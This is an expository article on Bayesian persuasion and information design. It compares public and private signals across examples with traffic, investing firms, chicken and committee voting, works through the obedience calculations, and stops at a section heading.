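# Private and public signals as ways to steer individual choices

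## States, beliefs and signals

Information design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to influence people's choices by controlling what they know. The influencer, or sender, decides who learns what, but gives no orders, pays nobody and leaves everyone's options unchanged. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the field much of its present form by working out when a sender can persuade a fully rational listener who knows exactly what the sender is doing. Economists have since applied the same tools to school grades, bank stress tests, voting and road traffic.

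A driver is heading into a city on a morning when the bridge may be blocked. The traffic authority knows whether it is. It can post the news on a roadside sign, which every passing driver reads, knowing that the others read it too. Or it can send messages to drivers' phones, which may differ from one driver to the next. The authority wants traffic to flow, while the driver wants to get to work. Phone messages may serve the authority better because they let it treat each driver separately, but this depends on how the drivers' choices affect one another, what exactly the authority wants, and whether drivers do what the messages suggest.

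### What a message does to a belief

The *state* is the uncertain fact that matters for the choice, which here is whether the bridge is blocked. The *designer* (called the "sender" in many papers) learns the state and decides who is told what. A *receiver* gets a signal and then chooses for their own benefit. Before getting a signal, the receiver has a *prior*, which is a probability for each state. Standard models assume that the designer starts with the same prior.

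Suppose the bridge is blocked on one day in five, and the phone shows a warning on 90% of blocked days and, through caution or error, on 10% of clear days. Bayes' rule gives the driver's new belief on seeing a warning:

Suppose the probability of the blocked state is 0.2, and a warning is sent with probability 0.9 when the state is blocked and 0.1 when it is not. After a warning, Bayes' rule gives P(blocked | warning) = P(warning | blocked) × P(blocked) ÷ P(warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

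On a day without a warning, the belief drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.03. A *signalling scheme* is a rule like this one, announced in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state.

Warnings come on 26% of days, so the average belief is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03, which equals the prior of 0.2 up to rounding. No scheme can change a Bayesian's average belief, only how beliefs spread around the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, so for any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, some scheme produces it. The designer has room to influence choices because people with different beliefs can make the same choice. A driver who is 5% sure of a blockage and a driver who is 30% sure may both take the bridge, and the designer loses nothing by lowering the second driver's belief to 5%.

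### One firm, one investment

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives a small example with the same structure. A firm decides whether to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal odds. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays −1 in the bad state and x in the good state, where x is between 0 and 1 (here 0.3). A government, the designer in this example, wants the firm to invest in both states.

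If the government says nothing, the firm's expected payoff from investing is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35, so it never invests. If the government always reveals the state, the firm invests only in the good state, which occurs half the time.

Now let the government commit to a scheme in between. In the good state it always recommends investing. In the bad state it recommends investing 30% of the time and staying out the other 70%. The firm knows all this. The arithmetic goes:

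- The firm hears "invest" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.
- On hearing it, the firm puts the chance of the good state at 0.5 ÷ 0.65 = 10/13, or about 0.77.
- Investing is then worth 10/13 × 0.3 − 3/13 × 1 = 0, the same as staying out.

The firm is indifferent, and the model assumes that it then does what the government prefers. This assumption matters little, because if the government cut the 30% to 29%, the firm would strictly gain by investing and would do so 64.5% of the time. The government recommends staying out only in the bad state, so the firm follows that recommendation too. The scheme therefore satisfies *obedience*, the condition that a receiver does best by following the recommendation it gets.

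| Scheme | "Invest" in good state | "Invest" in bad state | How often the firm invests | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | no message | no message | 0% | 0 |
| Full information | always | never | 50% | 0.15 |
| Partial information | always | 30% of the time | 65% | 0 |

The government can't raise investment any further. If it recommends investing in 40% of bad-state cases, the firm's belief in the good state after a recommendation falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, about 0.71. Investing would then lose 0.07 on average, so the firm ignores the advice and never invests. Schemes with more messages don't help either. The firm invests only if its belief in the good state is at least 10/13, and its beliefs must average 0.5, so it can invest at most 0.5 ÷ (10/13) = 65% of the time.

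A graph of the government's payoff against the firm's belief in the good state shows the solution. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 10/13 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that never dips below this graph rises in a straight line from 0 to the step at 10/13 and is flat afterwards. Its height at the prior, 0.5, is 0.65. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general one-receiver problem this way. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces the method back to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried about what American negotiating tactics might give away to the Russians.

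In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. The judge is not lied to and holds no mistaken beliefs, but convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

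Receivers with their own information are harder to influence. Bergemann and Morris give the firm a private hint that is right with probability q, and let the government base its advice on both the hint and the state. With x at 0.3, a hint that is right 70% of the time changes nothing, because the hint alone would never persuade the firm to invest. The government can still get the firm to invest 65% of the time. A hint that is right 90% of the time lowers that maximum to 56.5%. As q approaches 1, the maximum falls to 50%, the same as under full information, and the government has no influence. Similarly, traffic advice has little influence on a driver who can see the queue on the bridge.

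### Commitment

All of this depends on *commitment*, the designer's ability to bind itself to the announced scheme before learning the state. The government picks a scheme and the firm observes it. The state is then determined, a message is drawn at random according to the scheme, and the firm acts. The government doesn't need to know the state, as long as its messages can depend on it. Bergemann and Morris compare the designer to a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has.

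Without commitment, the government could choose its signal after learning the state, and it would recommend investing every time, even when the state is bad. The firm can work this out, so it learns nothing from the recommendation, and investment falls from 65% to zero.

Game theorists call this situation *cheap talk* when messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nothing binds the sender. In a standard case from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, the sender always wants the same one of two actions, so no message can carry information. Messages can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action 3/16 higher. The sender can't always be honest in equilibrium, because a sender who sees 0 would rather report 1/4, which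 leads to an action 1/16 from the sender's ideal instead of 3/16. But for some priors the sender can still credibly report whether the state is in the lower or upper pair. Sobel and Crawford (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in a broad class of such games, equilibrium messages reveal only which interval the state lies in. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the sender can commit, closer preferences can instead reduce how much the sender reveals.

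Costly signalling differs from signalling in information design, and the shared word causes a lot of confusion. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers workers who know their own productivity and employers who don't. Suppose less-skilled workers are worth 1 to an employer and skilled workers 2, and y units of education cost the less-skilled y and the skilled y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less-skilled workers skip school if 1 > 2 − y*, and skilled workers attend if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Employers can trust the diploma because earning it would cost less-skilled workers more than the extra pay. The signal in Spence's model is a costly action by the informed person, whereas in information design it is a free message that follows a published rule, and receivers trust it because the designer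 cannot depart from the rule.

Kamenica and Gentzkow offer several cases in which a real designer can bind itself like that: US law obliges prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, medical journals want trials registered before anyone enrols, and schools fix grading policies that apply to thousands of students. Wolitzky calls the assumption often inappropriate. A navigation service is an intermediate case. It has no legal duty to publish its rule, but it faces the same drivers every morning, so its reputation can partly substitute for a contract. Kamenica also reviews models in which the sender can sometimes alter the message after seeing it. In these models, lower credibility always hurts the sender and can leave the receiver better off, and under one further condition a small chance of tampering reduces the sender's payoff only slightly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that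 no form of communication can gain the sender more than full commitment does. The 65% is therefore the most the government could hope for, and a government with a weak reputation should expect less.

### More than one receiver

A *public signal* is one message that everyone sees and knows everyone sees. A *private signal* reaches only one receiver. It may differ from the messages other people get, and the designer may correlate them, for instance by ensuring that exactly one of two firms receives the recommendation to invest in the bad state. Whether a signal is public or private makes no difference with a single firm, but it can with two.

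Firm 1 has a reason to care what firm 2 heard only if firm 2's choice changes what investing is worth to firm 1. Bergemann and Morris include this effect in the example by adding ε to each firm's payoff if both invest. If ε is 0.1, a firm in the good state earns 0.4 by investing alongside the other and 0.3 by investing alone. The investments are then *strategic complements*, actions that become more attractive when more others take them. If ε is −0.1, investing together earns each firm only 0.2, and the investments are *strategic substitutes*, which become less attractive when more others take them. Driving on a road that slows down as it fills is another example of substitutes. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, used this distinction to work out when an aggressive move in one market helps or hurts a firm in another.

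The definitions concern only incentives, not harm or benefit in general. Suppose each firm gains the same amount from the other's investment whether or not it invests itself. That gain doesn't change either firm's incentive to invest, but it matters to a government that adds up everyone's payoffs.

When receivers affect one another, each has to consider what the others know as well as the state. John Harsanyi built the theory for this in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, where players may be unsure about payoffs, and even about what the other players know, but assign probabilities to the possibilities. The corresponding solution is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define it as a set of plans in which each player, for each piece of private information they might hold, gives a best reply to the other players' plans.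 For the drivers, a plan is a route for every message the phone might show. Obedience must hold for each driver given what their own message implies about the other drivers' messages. A game can have several such equilibria, and much of the theory lets the designer pick the one that people play, which is an optimistic assumption when people are trying to coordinate.

### "Personalised", and what counts as success

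People call a message "personalised" either because only the recipient sees it or because it fits the recipient's traits, and one can happen without the other. A navigation service that splits a thousand identical commuters at random between a bridge and a tunnel sends private messages that are not tailored to anyone. A roadside sign directing lorries to the ring road is public but tailored to a trait. Kamenica's review also separates the two, treating separate signals to each receiver as one extension of the basic model and receivers with private tastes as another. The comparison between private and public signals is about secrecy. Tailoring is a separate matter, since it can help a designer even when there is only one receiver.

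"Steering effectively" also needs a careful definition. One measure is how often people take the action the designer wants. By that measure, the partial scheme in the investment example beats full information, 65% to 50%. The other is total social cost, or equivalently total benefit, across everyone affected. If only the firm's profit counts, full information is better, because it earns the firm 0.15 on average while the partial scheme earns it nothing.

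A designer who shares a single receiver's goal should reveal everything. Bergemann and Morris point out that this stops being true with several receivers, even when the designer cares only about their joint good, because each one ignores how their own choice affects the rest. Hiding information can then leave everybody better off. Kamenica gives the example of Google easing congestion by sending drivers deliberately noisy traffic reports. High compliance can also be harmful. If a scheme gets 80% of drivers off a bridge but jams the side streets, an authority that counts only diverted cars will wrongly judge it a success.

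## Why separate recommendations can reach outcomes that one announcement cannot

A designer with several receivers can send each one any message and make the messages depend on one another in any way. But it only needs to consider schemes that recommend an action to each person, a result game theorists call the *revelation principle*. This turns the search for the best scheme into a standard calculation and shows what the designer gives up by making a single announcement to everyone.

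### From messages to recommendations

A traffic authority might send a driver one of four phone messages: "crash ahead", "slow traffic", "no news" or "all clear". In equilibrium, the driver takes the tunnel after either of the first two messages and the bridge after either of the others. Suppose the authority instead sends "tunnel" in place of the first two and "bridge" in place of the others. The driver now knows less, because "tunnel" could mean either "crash ahead" or "slow traffic". But the tunnel was the better route after each of those warnings, so it is still the better route when the driver can't tell which one applies.

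The authority can do the same for every driver. They all still take the routes they would have taken under the old messages, so each one faces the same mix of road conditions and traffic as before, and the argument holds for everybody at once. If a driver used to choose a route by tossing a coin after some message, the authority can toss the coin instead and recommend the resulting route.

Oyama's lecture slides *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2023) give the proof in symbols. For each old message, the chosen action satisfies an inequality that makes it at least as good as a given alternative. Multiplying each inequality by the probability that the receiver gets that message and takes that action, then adding up over all messages, gives the obedience condition for the new scheme. The converse is easier. Any rule that satisfies obedience is already a scheme, because the designer can send the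 recommendations themselves as messages.

To write obedience out in full, let P(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let σ(a | θ) be the probability that the designer recommends the combination of actions a in that state. Receiver i hears only their own part, aᵢ, and the others hear a₋ᵢ. Receiver i's payoff is uᵢ. For every action aᵢ that the designer might recommend and every alternative bᵢ, obedience requires

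Σ P(θ) × σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states θ and all combinations a₋ᵢ. The square bracket is what the receiver gains by obeying instead of switching to bᵢ in one particular situation. The probabilities weight that gain by how often the situation occurs together with the recommendation aᵢ. A receiver who has just heard aᵢ would divide the whole sum by the probability of hearing it, but dividing by a positive number can't change the sign, so the formula leaves that step out.

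Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, called any rule that passes all these tests a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. They also proved that the set of such rules shrinks as receivers know more on their own. For example, a driver who listens to the radio must find the advice worth following both after good news and after bad news, so one constraint becomes two. For the same reason, the designer gains nothing by explaining its recommendations, because an explanation only adds situations in which the receiver might disobey.

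The best scheme now solves a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities σ(a | θ), and everything else in the formulas is a fixed number. If v(a, θ) is the designer's payoff, the problem is to maximise Σ P(θ) × σ(a | θ) × v(a, θ) subject to the obedience constraints, with the probabilities in each state non-negative and adding up to 1. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, recommend first finding every scheme that satisfies the obedience constraints, then picking the one the designer likes best. The first step doesn't depend on the designer's goal, so two designers with opposite aims can use the same result.

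Computers solve linear programs quickly, but this one grows fast as the number of people rises. Two firms deciding whether to invest, with two possible states, give eight unknowns. Twenty drivers choosing between two routes, also with two possible states, give about two million.

Public signals are the special case in which everyone always gets the same message. After a public message, all receivers hold the same belief about the state and can work out each other's reasoning, so they play an ordinary equilibrium of the game with that belief. The designer can vary only which belief arises and which equilibrium follows. One announcement can still lead people to act differently, as with the roadside sign for lorries. Any public scheme can be turned into recommendations by the steps above, which makes it one of the candidates in the linear program. The best scheme overall therefore never does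 worse than the best public one, although a badly chosen private scheme easily can.

All this assumes that the designer gets to pick which equilibrium people play. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *What it is to Obey* that, when the state is uncertain, a designer needs this assumption to always be able to restrict itself to obedient recommendations. In one of his games, each of two people has a target action. One always does best by hitting the target, and the other wants to hit if the first hits and miss if the first misses. If they learn their targets but not their roles, both hitting and both missing are equilibria. If they also learn their roles, both hitting is the only equilibrium. A designer who fears the bad equilibrium should therefore tell people more than which action to take.

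### Chicken, where there is no state to learn

Private recommendations can help even when the designer knows nothing that the players don't. Aumann's (1987) *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* shows this with a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

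| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for payoffs of (2, 7) or (7, 2). In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then gives an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and going straight gives the same, 2/3 × 7, so neither driver gains by changing.

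A public lottery can mix these equilibria. If both drivers watch a coin toss that decides who swerves, each averages 4.5, less than the 4.67 each averages when both randomise independently. No lottery over the three equilibria that treats the drivers alike can give each more than 4.67, because the payoffs in any one equilibrium add up to at most 9.33.

Now let a mediator pick one of three outcomes with equal odds: both swerve, only Row swerves, or only Column swerves. The mediator privately tells each driver what to do and says nothing about the other's instruction. Obedience is easy to check:

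- A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "straight". Swerving pays 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4, and going straight pays 1/2 × 7 = 3.5.
- A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve". Going straight pays 7, and swerving pays 6.

Both obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5 on average. Aumann calls such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a Bayes correlated equilibrium with no uncertainty about the state. He introduced the idea in 1974 for a slightly larger game, without using recommendations. Forges and Ray (2024) describe that version in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. A device picks A, B or C, and one player learns only whether it picked A, while the other learns only whether it picked C. B is the valuable outcome because both players then yield, and neither can be sure that it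 has happened.

When drivers must be willing to follow their recommendations, solving the linear program gives a best payoff of 5.25 each. The mediator recommends that both swerve half the time, that only the first driver swerves a quarter of the time, and that only the second swerves the remaining quarter. A driver who hears "swerve" then puts the chance that the other is also swerving at 2/3, which makes swerving and going straight equally good. If the mediator recommended that both swerve any more often, that driver would do better by going straight. They cannot both earn 6 by always swerving, because a driver who was certain the other would swerve would go straight.

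Separate recommendations don't improve outcomes in every game. Forges and Ray note that in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss, correlation can't raise either player's payoff. They also report a proof by Liu (1996) that in a standard model of firms choosing how much to produce, with linear demand and constant unit costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, so a trade association's private recommendations to those firms would not change their output.

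Another of their examples shows that the timing of players' agreement can change what they earn. The game's only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. If the players can instead commit to a mediator's plan before hearing what it will have them do, there is an equilibrium in which both commit and each earns 4. Obedience is the stricter requirement because the receiver reads the advice first and can still reject it.

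### Two firms and an investment

Bergemann and Morris's investment example has two firms and, again, an uncertain state. As in the previous section, a firm gets 0.3 from investing in the good state and −1 from investing in the bad one, plus ε if the other firm invests too. The government still wants as much total investment as possible, so it doesn't care whether the two firms invest on the same occasions or on different ones.

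As with one firm, it should always recommend investing in the good state, which leaves two numbers to choose. Let p be the chance that a given firm hears "invest" in the bad state, and let r be the chance that both firms do. Multiplying the obedience constraint by 2 gives

(0.3 + ε) − p + ε × r ≥ 0, or p ≤ 0.3 + ε + ε × r.

The bracket is what the firm gains by investing alongside the other in the good state. The −p is what it loses by investing in the bad state, and ε × r adjusts that loss for when the other firm also invests. The government wants p as high as possible, so it should make r as large as possible if ε is positive and as small as possible if ε is negative. A public message fixes r at its largest value, p, because both firms hear the same thing. With private messages, r can be anything from p down to zero, provided p is no more than one half.

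Suppose ε = −0.1, so each firm earns less when the other also invests. With r = 0, the limit on p is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20. In the bad state, the government tells only firm 1 to invest 20% of the time, only firm 2 20% of the time, and neither firm 60% of the time. A firm told to invest is in the good state with probability 5/6, where it earns 0.2, and in the bad state with probability 1/6, where it loses 1. It breaks even, so it obeys. With a public message, p can be no more than 0.2 − 0.1 × p, which gives p = 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. The limit is lower because both firms get the same bad advice, so each loses 1.1 instead of 1, and the government has to mislead them less often.

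With ε = +0.1, each firm gains when the other also invests, and the ranking reverses. Private messages that never tell both firms to invest in the bad state allow p = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. A public message allows p = 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, because firms that invest in the bad state then do so together, and each loses only 0.9.

| How the government gives "invest" advice in the bad state | p when ε = −0.1 | p when ε = +0.1 |
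|---|---|---|
| Private, never to both firms | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Private, drawn independently for each firm | 0.196 | 0.417 |
| Public, always to both firms | 0.182 | 0.444 |

The middle row falls between the other two in both columns. If ε were zero, r would drop out of the constraint, and every row would read 0.3. Oyama solves the full linear program for this game and confirms that the top row is optimal for ε = −0.1 and the bottom row for ε = +0.1. He also shows that the constraint on "stay out" is satisfied automatically.

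Bergemann and Morris describe the government's interest in correlation here as instrumental. The government does not care whether the firms act together or apart, and it coordinates or separates their messages only to make its advice easier to obey.

Private messages add little to what a designer can achieve in this example. For ε = −0.1, private advice raises the share of all occasions on which a firm invests from 59.1% to 60%. In general, the private limit is 0.3 + ε and the public limit is that figure divided by 1 − ε. With these payoffs, the gap between them stays below two percentage points for every negative ε, so a stronger clash between the firms doesn't help much either.

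The gap widens if the government has a different goal. Suppose it wants at least one firm to invest, perhaps because a town needs one factory, and ε is still −0.1. The private scheme achieves this in 40% of bad states, because the government advises only firm 1 to invest in 20% of them and only firm 2 in another 20%. Under the best public scheme, the government announces that firm 1 should invest and firm 2 should stay out. Firm 1 then faces the same choice as the lone firm in the previous section, which the government could mislead into investing in only 30% of bad states. Overall, at least one firm invests 70% of the time with private advice and 65% of the time with public advice. Bergemann and Morris show that if investing in the good state pays more than 0.5 and ε is close enough to zero, private advice can ensure that at least one firm always invests.

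Unlike the players in chicken, the firms don't benefit from the secrecy, which serves the government instead. Each firm breaks even under the government's best scheme, but if the government revealed the state, each would earn an average of 0.1 with ε = −0.1 and 0.2 with ε = +0.1.

### What a private signal hides

A private signal can leave a receiver uncertain about both the state and what the other receivers heard. In persuasion with one receiver, only the state matters. Chicken has no state, so the whole gain, from 4.67 to 5 or more, comes from a driver not knowing the other's instruction. The private scheme for two competing firms needs both kinds of uncertainty at once. A firm told to invest can't tell whether the state is good or whether its rival was also told to invest, and learning either fact would reveal the other.

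A public signal can hide the state as well as private signals can, but it shows each firm what the other heard. When the firms' investments are complements, this doesn't hurt the designer, because a firm is more willing to invest if it knows the other got the same advice.

Sometimes the designer does best by giving people only partial information about both the underlying conditions and what others have learned. Bergemann and Morris describe an industry in which demand is uncertain and the designer wants to maximise total profit. Each firm wants its output to follow demand, but also wants to produce more when its rivals produce less. A single accurate forecast would make all firms raise or lower output together. For some values of the model's parameters, the best arrangement gives each firm a separate noisy signal of demand, with independent errors. Liu's result ruled out any gain from private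 messages in a similar industry with known demand. They help here because demand is uncertain and a firm can learn about it without finding out what its rivals have learned.

Schemes that rely on keeping each person's message private fail when people compare messages. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on the investment game and explains why this failure is unavoidable there. Under the private scheme for ε = −0.1, both firms hear "invest" only in the good state. If they share their messages, two copies of "invest" prove that the state is good, and anything else proves that it is bad. The firm that would have been misled stays out, and investment in the bad state drops from 20% to zero. The mediator's plan in chicken fails in the same way, because if the drivers learn that both heard "swerve", each wants to go straight.

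Ziegler points out that a firm planning to invest has a reason to lie to a competitor about what it heard, because it wants the competitor to stay out. But a phone screen or a forwarded email is hard to fake on the spot.

Such conversations don't affect the public scheme's 18%, since each firm already knows what the other heard. Suppose the firms see each other's messages on a fixed fraction of occasions, unconnected with the state, and follow the advice the rest of the time. The private scheme's 20% then shrinks by that fraction, and the government would do better with a public announcement if the firms compare messages more than one time in eleven.

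## Persuading people whose choices do not affect each other

When neither firm in the investment example cares what the other does, private and public advice raise total investment by the same amount. Private signals can still do better, but only because of the designer's goal or differences between the people being persuaded.

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied this case. The state is good or bad. Each receiver adopts something, such as a product or a project, or does not, and cares only about the state and their own choice. The designer's payoff depends on which people adopt. Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, call the highest probability with which the designer can get a receiver to adopt in the bad state that receiver's *persuasion level*:

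persuasion level = (P(good) ÷ P(bad)) × (gain from adopting in the good state ÷ loss from adopting in the bad state), capped at 1.

With even odds, a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 1, the persuasion level is 30%, as for the lone firm earlier.

The best private scheme recommends adoption to everyone in the good state. In the bad state, people will follow any pattern of recommendations that doesn't tell any of them to adopt more often than their persuasion level allows. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, point out that following the advice is best for each receiver whatever the others do, so the designer doesn't need to worry about which equilibrium people play.

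### One adopter of two, two votes of three

Suppose that every receiver has a persuasion level of 30%, and that the designer succeeds if at least one of two people adopts. A public message gives both people the same belief, and no public scheme can raise that belief to the required level in more than 30% of bad states. With private messages, the designer can ensure that the two people never both hear "adopt" in the bad state, so one of them adopts in up to 60% of bad states. The designer can use the same method when it needs two votes out of three, if each person votes for whatever they believe is right.

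| Goal | Private messages in the bad state | Private success | Public success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adopter of two | only A hears "adopt" 30% of the time, only B 30%, nobody 40% | 60% | 30% |
| At least two yes votes of three | only A and B hear "yes" 15% of the time, only A and C 15%, only B and C 15%, nobody 55% | 45% | 30% |

Each person in the table still gets bad advice in 30% of bad states. The public scheme wastes some of that advice by persuading two people when one would be enough, or three when two would be enough. In the voting example, the three voters' 30% chances add up to an average of 0.9 votes per bad state, and success takes two votes, so the designer can succeed in at most 45% of bad states. Including good states, where everyone adopts, the private schemes succeed 80% and 72.5% of the time, against 65% for the public ones. Receivers who care only about their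 own choices break even on average under all of these schemes, so they have no reason to prefer a public announcement.

When persuasion levels differ, dividing their sum by the number of people needed can overestimate the success rate. For example, if the levels are 90%, 10% and 10% and the designer needs two people, this method gives 1.1 / 2, or 55%. But every successful pair includes at least one of the two sceptics, so the success rate cannot exceed the sum of their levels, 20%. Babichenko and Barman use a general formula for getting k people to adopt. For each m from 0 to k − 1, it leaves out the m people who are easiest to persuade, adds up the levels of the rest and divides by k − m. The highest success rate in the bad state is the smallest of these results, or 1 if that is smaller.

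Dughmi and Xu give an example in which private signals do far better than public ones. There are n identical people, the good state has probability 1/(n + 1), and adopting earns 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. The designer needs just one adopter. It tells everyone to adopt in the good state, and in the bad state it tells only one person, chosen at random. Anyone told to adopt thinks the two states equally likely and is willing to adopt, so the designer always succeeds. With 99 people, the good state occurs 1% of the time, and the best public scheme succeeds 2% of the time.

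### How the goal decides

A goal is *supermodular* if each further adopter is worth at least as much to the designer when more people have already adopted. Supermodularity describes the designer's payoff, whereas strategic complements concern the receivers' own incentives. For supermodular goals, Arieli and Babichenko found that the designer should correlate the recommendations as much as possible. If everyone has the same persuasion level, then in the bad state either everyone hears "adopt" or nobody does, so a public message works just as well.

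If persuasion levels differ, recommendations have to be private even when they overlap as much as possible. Suppose that firm 1 gains 0.5 from a good investment, which gives it a persuasion level of 50%, while firm 2 stays at 30%. In the bad state, 30% of the time the government tells both firms to invest, 20% of the time it tells only firm 1, and 50% of the time it tells neither. If the firms could see each other's advice, firm 1 would know that the state was bad whenever it alone was told to invest, and it would stay out. For a government that counts investments, the private scheme yields an average of 1.4 investments per occasion, and the best public scheme 1.3.

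*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) gives a related result for goals that depend directly on what people believe. If the goal is supermodular in those beliefs and symmetric across receivers, the designer loses nothing by using public signals. One example is a public agency that supplies housing or transport to two markets and can supply the second more cheaply once it supplies the first.

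Other goals are *submodular*, the economists' term for having diminishing returns. A new adopter adds less when more people have already adopted, so the designer wants to avoid giving bad advice to many people at once. If only the number of adopters matters, the best scheme keeps that number as steady as possible in the bad state. With ten people, each advised to adopt 30% of the time in that state, it always picks exactly three at random. The goal of getting at least one adopter is an extreme case, where the second adopter adds nothing.

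When a goal requires a set number of votes, only the vote that reaches that number adds anything, so the goal fits neither description. *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Arieli, 2017), a seminar abstract, lists such supermajority goals among those the two researchers had solved. The solution is to persuade exactly the required number of people each time. If each of 100 voters can be persuaded in at most 30% of bad states and 51 votes are needed, private messages can win the vote in about 59% of bad states, and a public message in 30%.

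Arieli and Babichenko also found exactly when a public signal is optimal, using an idea from cooperative game theory called the *core*. The core is the set of all ways to divide the value of everyone adopting among the receivers so that any group's combined shares are at least what the designer would get if only that group adopted. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) restates the condition as a non-empty core, for goals in which even a single adopter is worth something.

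To see why in the simplest case, suppose everyone has the same persuasion level, such as 30%. If the value of everyone adopting can be divided in this way, the designer gets at most the combined shares of whichever group adopts. Each person adopts at most 30% of the time when the state is bad, so the designer's average payoff in that state is at most 30% of the value of everyone adopting. A public message already achieves this maximum.

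If no such division exists, private messages do better than public ones, and the gain can be calculated from the shares. If one adopter is needed of two, each person's share must be at least 1, so the smallest total is 2, but everyone adopting is worth only 1. The private success rate is therefore 2 × 30% = 60%. If two votes are needed of three, every pair's shares must add up to at least 1, so the smallest total is 1.5 and the private success rate is 1.5 × 30% = 45%.

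### Voters who ask when their vote counts

The 45% figure assumes *sincere* voters, who vote yes whenever they think the proposal is more likely than not to be worth the risk. Committee members may reason differently because they care about the decision, and a member's vote changes it only if the others are evenly split, which makes that member *pivotal*. So although members' votes don't directly affect each other the way cars in traffic do, each member has a reason to consider what the others have heard.

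The private scheme for two votes of three fails if members consider when their own votes matter. When a member hears "yes" in the good state, both colleagues hear it too, so the proposal passes whatever this member does. In the bad state, exactly one colleague also hears "yes", so this member's vote decides. The vote matters only when the proposal is bad, so a member who expects the others to follow their advice should vote no. Game theorists call this the swing voter's curse.

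Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, looked for private schemes that still work when voters reason this way. An earlier version, *Persuading Strategic Voters*, shows that unless the proposal needs unanimous support, the designer's best scheme under which sincere voting is an equilibrium never makes anyone pivotal. It persuades one more person than the proposal needs. Suppose three of five votes are required and each persuasion level is 30%. With sincere voters, the designer persuades three at a time and wins in 5 × 30% ÷ 3 = 50% of bad states. With strategic voters, it has to persuade four at a time and wins in 37.5%. In the three-member committee, it would have to persuade all three members, so the private scheme would become a public one that succeeds in 30% of bad states.

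Members have only a weak incentive to follow the advice, because no single vote makes a difference and each member would lose nothing by ignoring it. Kerman and Tenev note that everyone voting no regardless of the messages is also an equilibrium. Researchers rule it out by assuming people vote sincerely.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that in a committee the designer never does better with private persuasion than with public persuasion. But Wang uses "private" in a different sense. The designer chooses a test, and each member privately sees the result of a separate run, so the results are independent given the state. In one example, a drug company can either show all its trial data to a whole panel of regulators or run a separate trial for each group of specialists. In the private schemes above, the designer chooses everyone's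 signals jointly, so the signals can be correlated.

In the three-member committee, independent messages would serve the designer worse than a public message even if the members voted sincerely. If each member independently hears "yes" in 30% of bad states, at least two hear it in only 21.6% of them, compared with 30% for a public message. Strategic voting makes this worse for the designer, because each member also considers what the others' votes would reveal if their own vote were decisive. Wang found that the public channel remains at least as good for the designer however many tests the designer has to run, and that adding some private information doesn't help.

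Committee members can gain from separate tests because each can learn from how the others must have voted. Wang's condition for such a gain compares the preference of the cutoff member, whose vote completes the required majority, with the average preference of the other members. If the condition fails, public persuasion can be better for both the designer and the committee.

Private messages can also be useful when voting for the proposal has a personal cost. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes in which this cost differs from person to person. Under the designer's best scheme, voters with lower costs are more likely than others to support the proposal when it is the wrong choice.

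### Unequal votes and vetoes

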